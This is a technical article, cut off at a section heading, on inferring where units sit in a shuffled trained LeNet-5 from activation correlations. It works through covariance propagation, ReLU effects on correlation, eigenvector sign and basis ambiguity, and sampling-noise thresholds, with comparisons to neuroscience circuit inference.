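# Recovering a neuron's position in a trained network from activation correlations

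## The problem: shuffled units, a known architecture and no wiring

Localisation is the problem of working out where each unit sits in a trained artificial neural network using only a record of the units' activity. Neuroscientists face a similar problem because they can record many brain cells at once but usually cannot see how those cells connect.

A unit, or artificial neuron, is a small calculation. It multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds the results to a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Designers arrange units in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network can do a task such as reading handwritten digits. Before training, the designer fixes the architecture, which is the number of layers, the number of units in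 each layer and which units feed which.

Suppose someone shows a trained network a few thousand pictures, the image set, and records every unit's activation for every picture in a table with *n* rows, one per unit, and *m* columns, one per image. They then shuffle the rows and throw away the weights. The solver receives the shuffled table and the architecture, which specifies *n* positions. A position consists of a layer and, in layers laid out as grids, also a channel, a row and a column. The solver must return an assignment, which matches the table's rows one-to-one with the positions. It doesn't see the weights or the images. It knows that column 17, for example, is the same picture for every unit, but nothing else about that picture.

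Correctly assigning each unit to its position would also reveal the wiring diagram, because the architecture specifies which positions feed which. Only the strength and sign of each connection would remain unknown.

The full table contains more evidence than pairwise correlations do. With enough time, one could test, for instance, whether one unit's activation is an exact function of 25 others. The approach examined here is cruder but takes less computation. It keeps only the correlations between pairs of units and tests how much of the architecture can still be detected in them.

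### Convolution, channels and pooling

In a fully connected layer, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Networks for images usually begin with layers that have more local connections. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes the classic example, LeNet-5, a character-recognition network that was used commercially to read bank cheques.

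Each unit of a convolutional layer takes input from only a small square window of the previous layer. A grid of units shares one set of weights, so they all detect the same pattern in different places. Their outputs form a feature map. A layer has several feature maps, each with its own weights, and a unit's channel is the number of its map. Each unit has its own combination of channel and grid position, so two units that detect the same kind of edge in the top left and the bottom right of a picture are distinct.

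Pooling layers (LeCun and colleagues call them subsampling layers) shrink the maps. In LeNet-5 each pooling unit averages a 2×2 block of a single map, which halves the number of rows and columns.

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input image that can affect it. It grows with depth, because a unit in a later layer takes input from units that each cover a patch of the image.

### LeNet-5, layer by layer

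The input is a 32×32 grid of pixels. A 5×5 window fits into it at 28 positions in each direction, so each map in the first layer, C1, is a 28×28 grid of units. The six maps contain 4,704 units but only 156 trainable parameters, because all the units in a map share the same 25 weights and one bias. Horizontal neighbours in a map share 20 of their 25 input pixels.

S2 pools each C1 map separately, in non-overlapping blocks of four units. Each S2 unit adds up the four values in its block, multiplies the sum by a trainable coefficient, adds a trainable bias and passes the result through a sigmoidal function.

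C3 is another convolutional layer, with 16 maps. Six of them take input from three S2 maps each, nine from four, and one from all six. LeCun and colleagues wanted to limit the number of connections and to force the maps to learn different things by giving them different inputs. S4 then pools C3.

The S4 maps are small enough for C5's 5×5 window to cover them entirely, so C5 is in effect fully connected. F6 has 84 units, and the output layer has one for each digit.

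| Layer | Operation | Channels × rows × columns | Units | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 5×5 convolution | 6 × 28 × 28 | 4,704 | 5×5 |
| S2 | 2×2 pooling | 6 × 14 × 14 | 1,176 | 6×6 |
| C3 | 5×5 convolution | 16 × 10 × 10 | 1,600 | 14×14 |
| S4 | 2×2 pooling | 16 × 5 × 5 | 400 | 16×16 |
| C5 | 5×5 convolution | 120 × 1 × 1 | 120 | whole image |
| F6 | full connection | 84 | 84 | whole image |
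| Output | full connection | 10 | 10 | whole image |
| Total | | | 8,094 | |

C1 has 58 per cent of the units, while the last three layers together have 214, under 3 per cent. A method could misplace every unit in those three layers and still score 97 per cent, so overall localisation accuracy is not very informative unless it is broken down by layer.

The name "LeNet" also covers more than one network. Dive into Deep Learning's *LeNet*, a chapter of an online textbook, builds the version most students now meet. It takes 28×28 images, pads them with two blank pixels on each side, and keeps all the shapes in the table. But it changes the activation function, drops the trainable parameters in the pooling layers, and connects each C3 map to all six S2 maps. The 1998 output units measured the distance between F6 and a stored template, so a low output meant a good match. A high output means a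 good match in the textbook version, which would flip the sign of many correlations.

Without padding, the first maps shrink to 24×24 and the whole network to 5,814 units. The C3 wiring probably matters more for localisation, because connecting different maps to different inputs gives a solver some way to tell the channels apart, and full wiring removes it.

### The correlation matrix

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two units rise and fall together over the image set. Write *a<sub>ik</sub>* for the activation of unit *i* on image *k*, and *ā<sub>i</sub>* for that unit's average over all *m* images. The correlation between units *i* and *j* is then

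$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{m}(a_{ik}-\bar a_i)(a_{jk}-\bar a_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{m}(a_{ik}-\bar a_i)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{m}(a_{jk}-\bar a_j)^2}}$$

Correlation runs from −1 to 1. If one unit outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 on four images and another outputs 10, 20, 30, 40, their correlation is 1, because the measure ignores each unit's average level and scale. A third unit with outputs 4, 3, 2, 1 has a correlation of −1 with both. The correlations of a silent unit, whose activation never varies over the image set, are undefined because the denominator is zero.

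The correlation matrix contains these numbers for every pair. For LeNet-5 it has 8,094 rows and 8,094 columns, or 65,512,836 entries, which take up about half a gigabyte at eight bytes each. Since *r<sub>ij</sub>* equals *r<sub>ji</sub>* and the diagonal consists of ones, there are only 32,752,371 distinct pairs.

Shuffling the units reorders the rows and columns of the matrix together without changing the values, so any information about position has to come from the pattern of values. The number of possible orderings of 8,094 units has more than 28,000 digits, so trying them one by one is impossible.

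### Neighbouring problems

Several better-known problems look much like this one.

*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) defines model extraction as using access to a trained model to construct another with similar predictions or parameters. The attacker usually chooses the inputs and sees only the final outputs. The localisation solver instead sees every internal activation but cannot choose the inputs, and even a perfect assignment of units to positions gives it no weights. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes extraction attacks on small digit and clothing classifiers, 16 units wide with four or six hidden layers. The attacks recovered every unit except the dead and almost dead ones, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98 per cent of 100,000 random inputs. Agreement alone would not have shown that the weights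 were right because, as *Extraction meets Distillation* points out, a model can match a classifier's answers without sharing its weights.

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) covers "meta-model" attacks, which use machine learning to infer a hidden model's architecture and settings. In localisation, the solver already knows the architecture. For example, the solver knows that exactly 1,176 of the rows belong to S2, and a method can use such counts.

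The closest problem to this one is matching the units of two networks. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) describes running the same examples through two layers, correlating each unit of one with each unit of the other, and choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. The two layers generally come from corresponding places in different models, so each unit's layer is already known. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that units can also be matched by their weights, which requires no data. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) reports that weight matching aligned shuffled copies of a five-layer network and two standard image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18, with their originals without error. Unshuffling is therefore easy for anyone who has both the weights and an unshuffled copy.

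Localisation has neither. The distinction is slightly less clear for methods that learn from units whose positions are known, as the supervised method for LeNet did, but these methods learn a general rule for inferring a unit's position from its correlations and do not pair particular units.

Finally, a unit's position is distinct from its function. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) used methods borrowed from neuroscience to study function. They looked for groups of units that act together in response to specific stimuli, and removed units to see how performance suffered. In the textbook LeNet, some of the six first-layer channels learn to detect brightness and others the edges of a garment, but Dive into Deep Learning notes that which channel does which varies between training runs. Knowing that a unit detects left edges is therefore not enough to identify its channel number.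 In some layers the numbering is purely a convention, because reordering a hidden layer's units together with their weights leaves the computed function unchanged, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains.

### Why ask this of an artificial network

Neuroscience motivates this problem. Modern instruments can record the activity of thousands of neurons in a behaving animal, but *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) stresses that such recordings capture a circuit's outputs and not the synapses that produce them. Measuring both activity and wiring takes enormous effort. For the MICrONS dataset, introduced in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, researchers imaged the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one mouse and aligned it with an electron-microscope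 reconstruction containing more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Even in this dataset, only some of the neurons have detailed, proofread wiring.

So people try to infer the wiring from the activity, and they disagree about how well this can work. Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) reported that in networks with strong feedback loops, the inferred connections are systematically wrong, however much data there is and even when every neuron is recorded. In *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated cultures of 512 neurons, where they could check each inferred connection against the true one. Accuracy depended on the network's wiring and its activity, and was generally highest when the activity was between network-wide synchrony and noise. They warn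 against treating inferred connections as a substitute for anatomy.

Wakhloo and Mizera (2026) are more hopeful. In *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, they show mathematically that correlations can reveal direct connections in a broad class of large networks if their activity is steady and asynchronous. Their method depends on timing, because a direct connection produces a faster peak in the correlation between two neurons than a path through a third. In one simulation they recorded 200 of 1,000 neurons for 5.6 hours and reconstructed connections between example pairs.

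An artificial network avoids much of the difficulty of the biological problem. The recording is complete and free of noise, and each unit's true position is known. LeNet also has no feedback loops, so the bias that Fiete Lab describes should not arise in that form. The one direct attempt to locate units from correlations placed them all correctly, but only by combining features from several image sets.

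But LeNet is harder to work with than a brain in some ways. It produces one number per unit per image, with no time course, so Wakhloo and Mizera's method for separating direct from indirect connections can't be used. In the basic form of their theory, each cell also receives independent fluctuating input, whereas all of LeNet's units respond to the same image. Two unconnected units can therefore rise and fall together because images that are bright in one unit's receptive field tend to be bright in the other's. Such correlations come from the images rather than the wiring, and they can mislead a solver. Brains, however, don't come with an exact list of positions to fill, although neuroscientists do have a coarser version of the task, which is to predict a recorded neuron's anatomical region from its activity.

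The question matters for interpretability, the effort to understand what trained networks compute internally, because researchers often assume that units with correlated activations share a function. If correlations also reflect where units sit, some of these units may be neighbours in the architecture without sharing a function.

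## Why wiring leaves traces in correlations

Two units that take input from the same lower units tend to have correlated activations, even if neither connects to the other. The architecture determines which units share inputs, so it shapes the correlation matrix. We can calculate this effect exactly for units that only add up their weighted inputs.

### Covariance through a linear layer

The covariance of two units is the product of their deviations from their own means, averaged over the image set. Dividing it by both units' standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation. A unit's covariance with itself is its variance.

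Put the activations of one layer in a list *x*, and the weights of the next layer in a table *W* with one row per unit and one column per input. Where the architecture has no connection, *W* has a zero. A linear unit outputs its weighted sum without applying any further function, so the next layer's activations are *y* = *Wx*. (Biases shift a unit's mean and its activations equally, so they drop out.) If *S* is the covariance matrix of *x*, then

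$$\operatorname{Cov}(y,y) = W S W^{\top}, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(y,x) = W S,$$

where *W*<sup>⊤</sup> is *W* with its rows written as columns. The first formula gives the covariances within the new layer and the second those between the two layers. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, treat the first as a standard result, and *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (2025) applies it to convolutional as well as dense (fully connected) layers. Both works assume inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. The covariance formulas themselves don't need that assumption, only linear units.

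For a single pair of units, the first formula becomes

$$\operatorname{Cov}(y_i,y_j)=\sum_a\sum_b W_{ia}\,S_{ab}\,W_{jb}.$$

Each term corresponds to a path from unit *i* down to an input *a*, across to an input *b* that covaries with it, and up to unit *j*. If the inputs are white noise, meaning independent values with equal variance, *S<sub>ab</sub>* is zero unless *a* and *b* are the same input, so only inputs that feed both units contribute.

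When the inputs are white noise, the second formula reduces to the weights times a constant, so every missing connection appears as a zero covariance between the layers. For other inputs, multiplying *WS* by the inverse of *S* recovers *W*, and so the wiring, provided that *S* has an inverse. But a solver would first have to know which rows of the shuffled table belong to the lower layer, which is part of what localisation is meant to determine. *S* also often has no inverse. LeNet-5's first layer has 4,704 units above 1,024 pixels, so if those units were linear, most of them would be exact combinations of the others and their covariance matrix could not be inverted.

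### A row of units with three inputs each

In a simple example, a network receives a long row of white-noise inputs, each with variance 1. Each unit in layer one sums three adjacent inputs, and each unit in layer two sums three adjacent layer-one units. We ignore the ends of the row.

A layer-one unit has variance 3 because each of its three inputs contributes 1. It shares two inputs with an adjacent unit, so their covariance is 2 and their correlation is 2/3. Units two places apart share one input and have a correlation of 1/3, and units further apart are uncorrelated.

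A layer-two unit covers five inputs and counts the middle three more than once, so its weights are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. Its variance is 1 + 4 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 19. The next unit has the same weights shifted by one input. Multiplying the overlapping weights and adding the products gives the covariance between the two units, 2 + 6 + 6 + 2 = 16. Their correlation is 16/19, or about 0.84.

| Distance along the row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
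|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer one | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer two | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0 |

Correlation therefore grows stronger between neighbours and extends further along the row in deeper layers. Shuffling the units removes the information about distance, but a layer-one unit still correlates with four others in its layer and a layer-two unit with eight.

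The difference between layers shrinks quickly, though. Neighbours correlate at 0.89 in a third such layer and 0.92 in a fourth. Correlations still reach two places further on each side with each layer, but the outermost ones become tiny (0.007 in layer three). With 3,000 images, two unrelated units would typically show a correlation of about 0.02 by chance, so a solver could not detect how far the correlations reach.

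*Blurs Behave Like Ensembles* (2021) derives the covariance between neighbouring units for a filter with any three weights as (*w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>3</sub>) times the input variance. It also reports that, in a test with Gaussian noise and randomly weighted convolutional networks, one layer made nearby units covary. Five layers with a nonlinear function between them made more distant units covary too, and strengthened the relationship between neighbours.

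### Strong correlation without a connection

In the same example, units with no direct connection can correlate more strongly than units with one. Two neighbours in layer one are not connected, yet they correlate at 0.67. A layer-one unit is connected to the input at the centre of its window but correlates with it at only 1/√3, or 0.58, because the other two inputs supply two-thirds of the unit's variance. A layer-two unit correlates at 0.69 with the input at its centre, two layers down, although the two are connected only indirectly.

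The same thing happens between two recorded layers, which matters in the LeNet problem because the solver's table doesn't include the pixels. A layer-two unit correlates at 0.93 with the layer-one unit at the centre of its window and at 0.79 with the two at the edges. The next layer-one unit outside the window has no connection to it but still correlates with it at 0.40. Its neighbour in layer two, also unconnected to it, correlates with it at 0.84, which is higher than the connected units at the window's edges, so no correlation cut-off separates connected pairs from unconnected ones.

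A method that infers a connection wherever it finds a high correlation would therefore get many connections wrong. A method that compares whole patterns of correlation, which eigenvectors can summarise, is more likely to work.

Neuroscientists call this the common-input problem. They can repeat a stimulus and study how the responses vary between repeats, as in the retinal recordings of *Separating intrinsic interactions from extrinsic correlations in a network of sensory neurons* (2018). LeNet responds identically every time it receives the same image, so there would be no variation to study.

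Real images add to the problem because their pixels are already correlated. *Integrating Flexible Normalization into Mid-Level Representations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) examined AlexNet, a much larger image classifier than LeNet, and found that response strengths in the second layer were correlated even between units whose filters overlapped by less than 20 per cent.

### Shared filters and pooling

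The example used equal weights. Other weights can give very different results, even with the same connections:

| Filter | Correlation of neighbours | Correlation two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 1, −2, 1 | −0.67 | 0.17 |

The correlations between neighbouring units depend on what the network has learned as well as on its architecture. A convolutional layer limits this variation within a channel by using the same filter at every position. With white-noise inputs, the covariance of two units in a channel depends only on the distance and direction between them, so every unit away from the border has the same pattern of correlations around it. This repetition helps to identify a channel's units as a group. It also means that a unit's own pattern doesn't help to find its row and column unless the unit is near a border, so a solver has to infer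 the grid from the correlations between specific pairs of units.

Sharing weights also tends to make the outputs of neighboring units similar, because adjacent patches of an image usually look alike and any given filter tends to respond similarly to similar patches. If each place had its own random weights, similar patches would not on average produce similar outputs. *Why bigger is not always better* (2019) calculates the covariance between units over random draws of the weights, with the images fixed. Units at different places can covary in a convolutional network but not in a locally connected network, which has the same small windows but separate weights at each place.

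Units in different channels can also correlate, because they share inputs. A unit with the filter 1, 1, 1 has no correlation with a −1, 0, 1 unit at the same position, but correlates at 0.41 with the one a place to its left and at −0.41 with the one a place to its right. A solver that aligned two channels by matching their most strongly correlated units would be off by one place.

Pooling interrupts the rise of neighbour correlation with depth, so a higher correlation doesn't always mean a deeper layer. Suppose a pooling layer averages separate pairs of units from layer one of the example. Adjacent pooling units then correlate at 0.40, down from 0.67, because their centres are two places apart on the original row. If another three-input layer follows, the correlation rises again to 0.78. LeNet-5 has larger windows, but with equal weights and white-noise images, its correlation between horizontal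 neighbours would also drop, from 0.80 in C1 to 0.67 in S2.

One step after pooling corresponds to two steps before it. *Exploring the Function Space of Deep-Learning Machines* (2017) follows correlations through a convolutional network whose grid spacing doubles at every block, and corrects for this by multiplying the distance between two sites by two for each block.

Pooling also produces strong correlations. In the example, each pooling unit correlates at 0.91 with each of the two units it averages. Because a pooling unit takes input from only one channel, we can use these correlations to match a pooled map to the map below it.

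### What a nonlinear function does to correlation

Most units apply a nonlinear function to their weighted sum. A common choice in modern networks is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Betken, Micali and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Central limit theorems for the outputs of fully convolutional neural networks*, study networks with fixed weights and random inputs, which is also the setting of localisation. They give the exact covariance of two ReLU outputs when the sums going in are jointly Gaussian, meaning that any weighted combination of them is Gaussian too, with a mean of zero. Dividing by the variance of a ReLU output turns their result into a correlation. If the sums correlate at *r*, the outputs correlate at

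$$r' = \frac{\sqrt{1-r^2} + r\,(\pi - \arccos r) - 1}{\pi - 1}.$$

| Before ReLU | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.67 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ReLU | 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.22 | −0.38 | −0.47 |

Negative correlations shrink much more than positive ones because a ReLU unit's output can't go below zero, however high the other unit's output is. Even two units whose sums are exact opposites have a correlation of only −0.47.

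*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general formula that accounts for the asymmetry. The formula writes the output covariance as a weighted sum of powers of the input covariance. For two ReLU units whose sums have mean zero, none of the weights is negative. The odd powers keep the sign of *r*, but the even powers are always positive, so the even powers add to a positive correlation and cancel part of a negative one.

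The original LeNet-5 used S-shaped functions. If such a function is symmetric about zero and the sums have zero mean, the even terms vanish, and positive and negative correlations shrink equally. No function can strengthen a correlation *r* between jointly Gaussian sums, because transforming each sum separately can produce a correlation of at most |*r*|. *On Maximal Correlation, Mutual Information and Data Privacy* (2015) uses this result.

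The ReLU formula always increases with *r*, so it shrinks the correlations without changing their order, but the order can change when units have different biases. Thompson and McCrory's formulas cover sums with any mean. If both means are one standard deviation below zero, each unit is active on about 16 per cent of images, and a correlation of 0.67 shrinks to 0.48, while one of −0.67 shrinks to −0.10. If both means are one standard deviation above zero, 0.67 shrinks only to 0.65. Units in one channel share a bias, so in the white-noise example the order stays the same within each channel but can change when correlations from different channels are compared.

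With ReLU, as in the linear example, a stronger correlation does not always mean a direct connection. Unconnected neighbours in layer one correlate at 0.60, while a unit and its central input correlate at 0.49.

These figures are exact only in the first nonlinear layer, and only for Gaussian inputs. For images of digits, the formula is approximate even in that layer. Thompson and McCrory point out that treating the sums as Gaussian in later layers is an approximation, since ReLU outputs are not Gaussian. Wu and colleagues therefore also track cumulants, higher-order statistics that are zero for a Gaussian distribution and so measure the departure from it.

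Pearson correlation might also miss nonlinear relationships. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) matched units between trained AlexNet-style networks by correlation, then repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures any kind of statistical dependence. The results were much the same, with seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer unchanged. This is some reassurance, although the paper only compared units in the same layer.

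### Dense layers and training

In a dense layer, every unit receives the same inputs, so the overlap between units' inputs can't reveal their positions. Any differences in correlation between pairs of units depend on the weights.

With white-noise inputs, the correlation of two linear units is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights. For random weights, this is usually close to zero, with a typical size of 1/√*n* for *n* inputs. Wu and colleagues give the same scaling for covariances in wide random networks. LeNet-5's F6 has 120 inputs per unit, so the typical correlation is about 0.09. A unit's correlation with each of its own inputs is also typically about 0.09, so connected and unconnected pairs in a random dense layer have correlations of similar size.

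*The Neural Tangent Link Between CNN Denoisers and Non-Local Filters* (2020) draws a similar contrast for very wide networks, again averaging over random weights. The covariance in dense layers has no preferred direction, whereas convolutional layers have rich covariances between positions within a channel. Correlations between channels behave more like those in dense layers. Betken and colleagues found clusters of strongly correlated channels in randomly weighted convolutional networks, but these gradually disappeared as the networks became deeper and wider.

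Training changes *W*, and with it *WSW*<sup>⊤</sup>. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) tracked the weights of a network with seven hidden layers as it learned to classify small photographs. The weights started as white noise, and training mainly amplified them along a few directions. This amplification should raise correlations throughout a layer, because the layer's units come to respond to the same few patterns. If one pattern accounted for half of every unit's variance, any two units in F6 would correlate at roughly 0.5 or −0.5 instead of 0.09. Such correlations could help identify a unit's layer but would make units within that layer harder to tell apart.

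How much this depends on the training run is less clear. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) compared networks initialised with random weights to networks initialised with constant weights. In the random case, correlations between weights start near zero and change during training. In almost all layers, one of the two measures of weight correlation ended at similar values for both initialisations. If activation correlations behave the same way, the rule a solver learns for recognising layers in one trained network may work on another.

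## How eigenvectors turn correlations into coordinates

Each unit in LeNet-5 has 8,093 correlations with other units. Eigenvectors can compress them into a few numbers that work like map coordinates, because units with similar patterns of correlation get similar numbers.

An eigenvector of the correlation matrix is a list of numbers *v*, one per unit and not all zero, that satisfies

$$\sum_{j} r_{ij}\,v_j = \lambda\,v_i$$

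for every unit *i*. The left-hand side adds up all the units' numbers, weighting each by that unit's correlation with unit *i*. For most lists, this calculation changes different units' numbers in different proportions. For an eigenvector, it multiplies them all by the same factor λ, the eigenvalue.

A matrix for *n* units has *n* eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and their eigenvalues add up to *n*. The usual convention puts the largest eigenvalue first and scales each eigenvector so that its squared entries add up to one. If *v<sub>ik</sub>* is unit *i*'s entry in the *k*-th eigenvector, we can rebuild every correlation from

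$$r_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lambda_k\, v_{ik}\, v_{jk}.$$

Terms with small eigenvalues contribute little, so a unit's entries in the first few eigenvectors, called its eigenvector features, summarize its correlations. Shuffling the units shuffles the entries of every eigenvector in the same way, so each unit keeps its own features. Statisticians call this calculation principal component analysis.

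### A line of five units

Take five units in a row, each of which adds up two adjacent white-noise inputs. Neighbours share one of their two inputs, so they correlate at 1/2, and all other pairs are uncorrelated. The first two eigenvectors, scaled here for easy reading, are:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading eigenvector (eigenvalue 1.87) | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
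| Second eigenvector (eigenvalue 1.50) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

We can check the middle unit by hand. Its entry in the leading eigenvector is 1, and half the sum of its neighbours' entries is 0.87. Adding these gives 1.87, which is 1.87 times the original entry.

The leading eigenvector gives a unit's distance from the middle of the line, and the second separates the two ends. Neither is enough alone, since units 1 and 5 have the same entry in the leading eigenvector and units 1 and 2 have the same entry in the second. But no two units share both entries, so the pair identifies every unit, provided we know which end of the line has the positive entries in the second eigenvector.

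The last eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of only 0.13, is much less useful as a map. Its entries are proportional to 0.50, −0.87, 1, −0.87 and 0.50, so neighbours have opposite signs.

### A ring of eight units

Joining the ends of a line of eight such units makes a ring in which every unit has two neighbours. The leading eigenvector, with eigenvalue 2, then has the same entry for every unit, so it contains no information about position.

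The next eigenvalue, 1.71, has two independent eigenvectors. One pair has entries proportional to the cosine and sine of 0°, 45°, 90° and so on, which places the eight units at equal steps around a circle. Rotating that circle by any angle, or reflecting it, gives another equally valid pair. A unit at (1, 0) in one solution could be at (0.71, 0.71) in another, and software returns just one of them. Neighbours are 45° apart in every solution, so only the units' arrangement relative to one another is fixed.

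A square feature map can have the same problem. If correlations fall off equally fast horizontally and vertically, the eigenvector that separates left from right has the same eigenvalue as the one that separates top from bottom. Software may then return two diagonal directions instead of rows and columns.

### Arbitrary signs

If *v* is an eigenvector, so is −*v*, and the correlation matrix doesn't determine which one the software returns. This can cause errors in a classifier, a program that learns to predict positions from eigenvector features in one network, where the positions are known, and then predicts them in another. Suppose it learns from a line of five units in which the left end is positive in the second eigenvector. If the software makes the left end negative in the next network, the classifier will swap unit 1 with unit 5 and unit 2 with unit 4, and only the middle unit will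 be right. With 20 eigenvectors, there are more than a million possible combinations of signs.

Lim, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning*, compared several remedies on a task with the same difficulty. They predicted a property of small molecules, using eigenvectors of a matrix built from the chemical bonds to describe where each atom sits. With one type of prediction network and eight eigenvectors, the errors were:

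| Treatment of the signs | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| No eigenvectors | 0.252 |
| Choose the sign by a fixed rule | 0.298 |
| Take absolute values | 0.204 |
| Flip signs at random during training | 0.198 |
| SignNet | 0.121 |

SignNet, the paper's own method, passes both *v* and −*v* through the same small network and adds the outputs, so the result doesn't depend on the sign. The fixed rule for choosing the sign did worse than using no eigenvectors. The line of five shows one way such rules can fail. The entries of its second eigenvector add up to zero, and its largest positive and negative entries are the same size, so a rule based on the total or on the largest entry can't choose a sign.

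However, ignoring the sign loses information. The absolute values of the second eigenvector in the line are 0.87, 0.87, 0, 0.87 and 0.87, which makes units 1 and 5 indistinguishable. In a follow-up paper, *Expressive Sign Equivariant Networks for Spectral Geometric Learning*, Lim, Robinson and colleagues (2023) proved that if all the eigenvalues are distinct, any method that ignores signs gives mirror-image points the same description.

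They propose keeping the signs and comparing points in pairs. The product of two units' entries is the same whichever sign the software returns. In the line, the product is 0.75 for units 1 and 2 and −0.75 for units 1 and 5. A solver can therefore place units 1 and 2 on the same side without determining which side. Whether anything else distinguishes left from right depends on the network's symmetries.

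### Equal and nearly equal eigenvalues

Rotation can make a classifier fail just as badly. If the ring's circle is rotated by 45° in the second network, a classifier trained on the first will assign every unit its neighbour's position.

Products solve this problem too, if we add them over all the eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue. For the ring, this sum is about 0.18 for neighbours and −0.25 for units on opposite sides, however we turn the circle. Lim and colleagues use these sums in BasisNet, another method in their 2022 paper. They found repeated eigenvalues in 64 per cent of the molecules in their dataset.

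In a trained network, eigenvalues are less likely to be exactly equal, but some are likely to be nearly equal. In a line of 28 units, as long as one side of a C1 map, the two largest eigenvalues are 1.994 and 1.977. Slightly different weights or images could blend the two eigenvectors or reverse their order. If the order reversed, the classifier's first input would contain what its second input contained during training. If the eigenvectors that separate left from right and top from bottom in a feature map swap places, the classifier will confuse columns with rows.

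*Equivariant and Stable Positional Encoding for More Powerful Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the space spanned by several eigenvectors can be much more stable than any one of them. Its method, PEG, therefore treats them as a single block and ignores the differences between their eigenvalues. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Expressive Positional Encodings for Graphs*, argue that this discards too much. They instead multiply each eigenvector's contribution by a smooth function φ of its eigenvalue:

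$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \varphi(\lambda_k)\, v_{ik}\, v_{jk}.$$

Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues get nearly equal weights, so blending or swapping them hardly changes *s<sub>ij</sub>*. The method, called SPE, learns several functions that compute these weights from the eigenvalues.

On the molecule task, using a different prediction network from the one in the table, SPE's error with eight eigenvectors was 0.074, compared with 0.103 for SignNet and 0.144 for PEG. With all the eigenvectors, PEG's error rose to 0.188, which is worse than the 0.177 without any. This makes sense because the unweighted sum over all the eigenvectors is zero for every pair of different points in every molecule.

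Huang and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a molecule is active as a drug, then tested them on molecules with core structures absent from the training data. This test is closer to applying a classifier to a new network. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, SPE scored 69.6 and a model without eigenvectors scored 68.0. SignNet (66.4) and BasisNet (66.3), whose eigenvector features are unstable, did worse than the model without eigenvectors. On molecules of sizes absent from the training data, SPE only matched the model without eigenvectors.

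These remedies are harder to use on LeNet than on molecules, which have few atoms. SPE needs a number for every pair of points, so LeNet-5 would require a table of 65.5 million entries for each function φ. That gives up much of the compression that made eigenvectors attractive.

### Too few images

Measured correlations contain chance variation, and so do their eigenvectors. If *n* units were independent, every eigenvalue would approach 1 as the number of images grew. With only *m* images, chance correlations spread the eigenvalues out. The Marchenko-Pastur threshold gives the approximate upper limit of this spread when *n* and *m* are both large:

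$$\lambda_+ = \left(1+\sqrt{n/m}\right)^2.$$

For LeNet-5's 8,094 units, the threshold is 7.0 with 3,000 images and 1.9 with 60,000. Eigenvectors whose eigenvalues fall below it may be only noise, in which case a classifier trained on them would learn chance patterns in one image set that don't recur in another. With 3,000 images, at least 5,095 eigenvalues are exactly zero, and their eigenvectors can be rotated arbitrarily among themselves.

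Strong local correlation can produce eigenvalues well above this noise. With equal weights and white-noise images, a single C1 map would have a leading eigenvalue a little under 25. But a long line of units with a neighbour correlation of 1/2 has no true eigenvalue above 2, so 3,000 images would not be enough to detect its pattern among 8,094 units.

An eigenvector above the threshold can still point in the wrong direction. *Surprising Asymptotic Conical Structure in Critical Sample Eigen-Directions* (2013) shows that when the number of variables stays large relative to the sample size times the eigenvalue, the estimated eigenvector settles at a fixed angle from the true one. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) calls this inconsistency perhaps the least recognised problem of principal component analysis with many variables. If there were a single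 pattern among otherwise independent units, the standard formula would put an eigenvector with a true eigenvalue of 5 off by about 45°, given 8,094 units and 3,000 images.

The obvious remedies are to record more images and to discard eigenvectors below the threshold. The threshold is only a guide, because real units are far from independent. It also doesn't remove confounding correlations, which come from the images rather than the wiring, and adding more images of the same kind doesn't remove them either.

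### Groups of neurons

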